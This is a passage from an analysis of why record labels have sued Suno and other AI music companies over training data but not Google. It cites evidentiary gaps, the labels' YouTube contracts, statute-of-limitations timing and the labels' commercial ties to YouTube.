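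The labels also have less evidence against Google than against Suno. Suno has admitted downloading audio from YouTube, while Google has not disclosed which recordings it used. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that the labels accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's protection against downloads. That claim would be especially hard to bring against Google, which runs YouTube and already has the files. Still, the labels sued Suno in 2024 without seeing its training data, so a lack of evidence might not have stopped them from suing Google.

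The labels' contracts with YouTube could be a stronger reason. The contracts might permit training or give the labels a private way to settle a dispute, but the terms are not public.

The labels also risk little by waiting. US copyright law generally gives owners three years to sue, and a fair use decision in the Suno case would help them judge how strong a claim against Google might be. A win for the labels in that case could lead to a deal with Google. Complete Music Update argues that a requirement to license training music would give Google an advantage over start-ups, because Google already has contracts with the industry.

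The most likely reason the labels have not sued Google is that they already do business with it. YouTube pays the music industry billions of dollars a year, so a label that sued Google would be suing one of its largest customers. Universal also joined YouTube's AI Music Incubator in 2023, and both Universal and Warner took part in Dream Track. Those projects do not explain why Sony has not sued, but Sony's recordings are on YouTube too. This relationship with all three labels clearly distinguishes Google from Suno, Udio and Anthropic.
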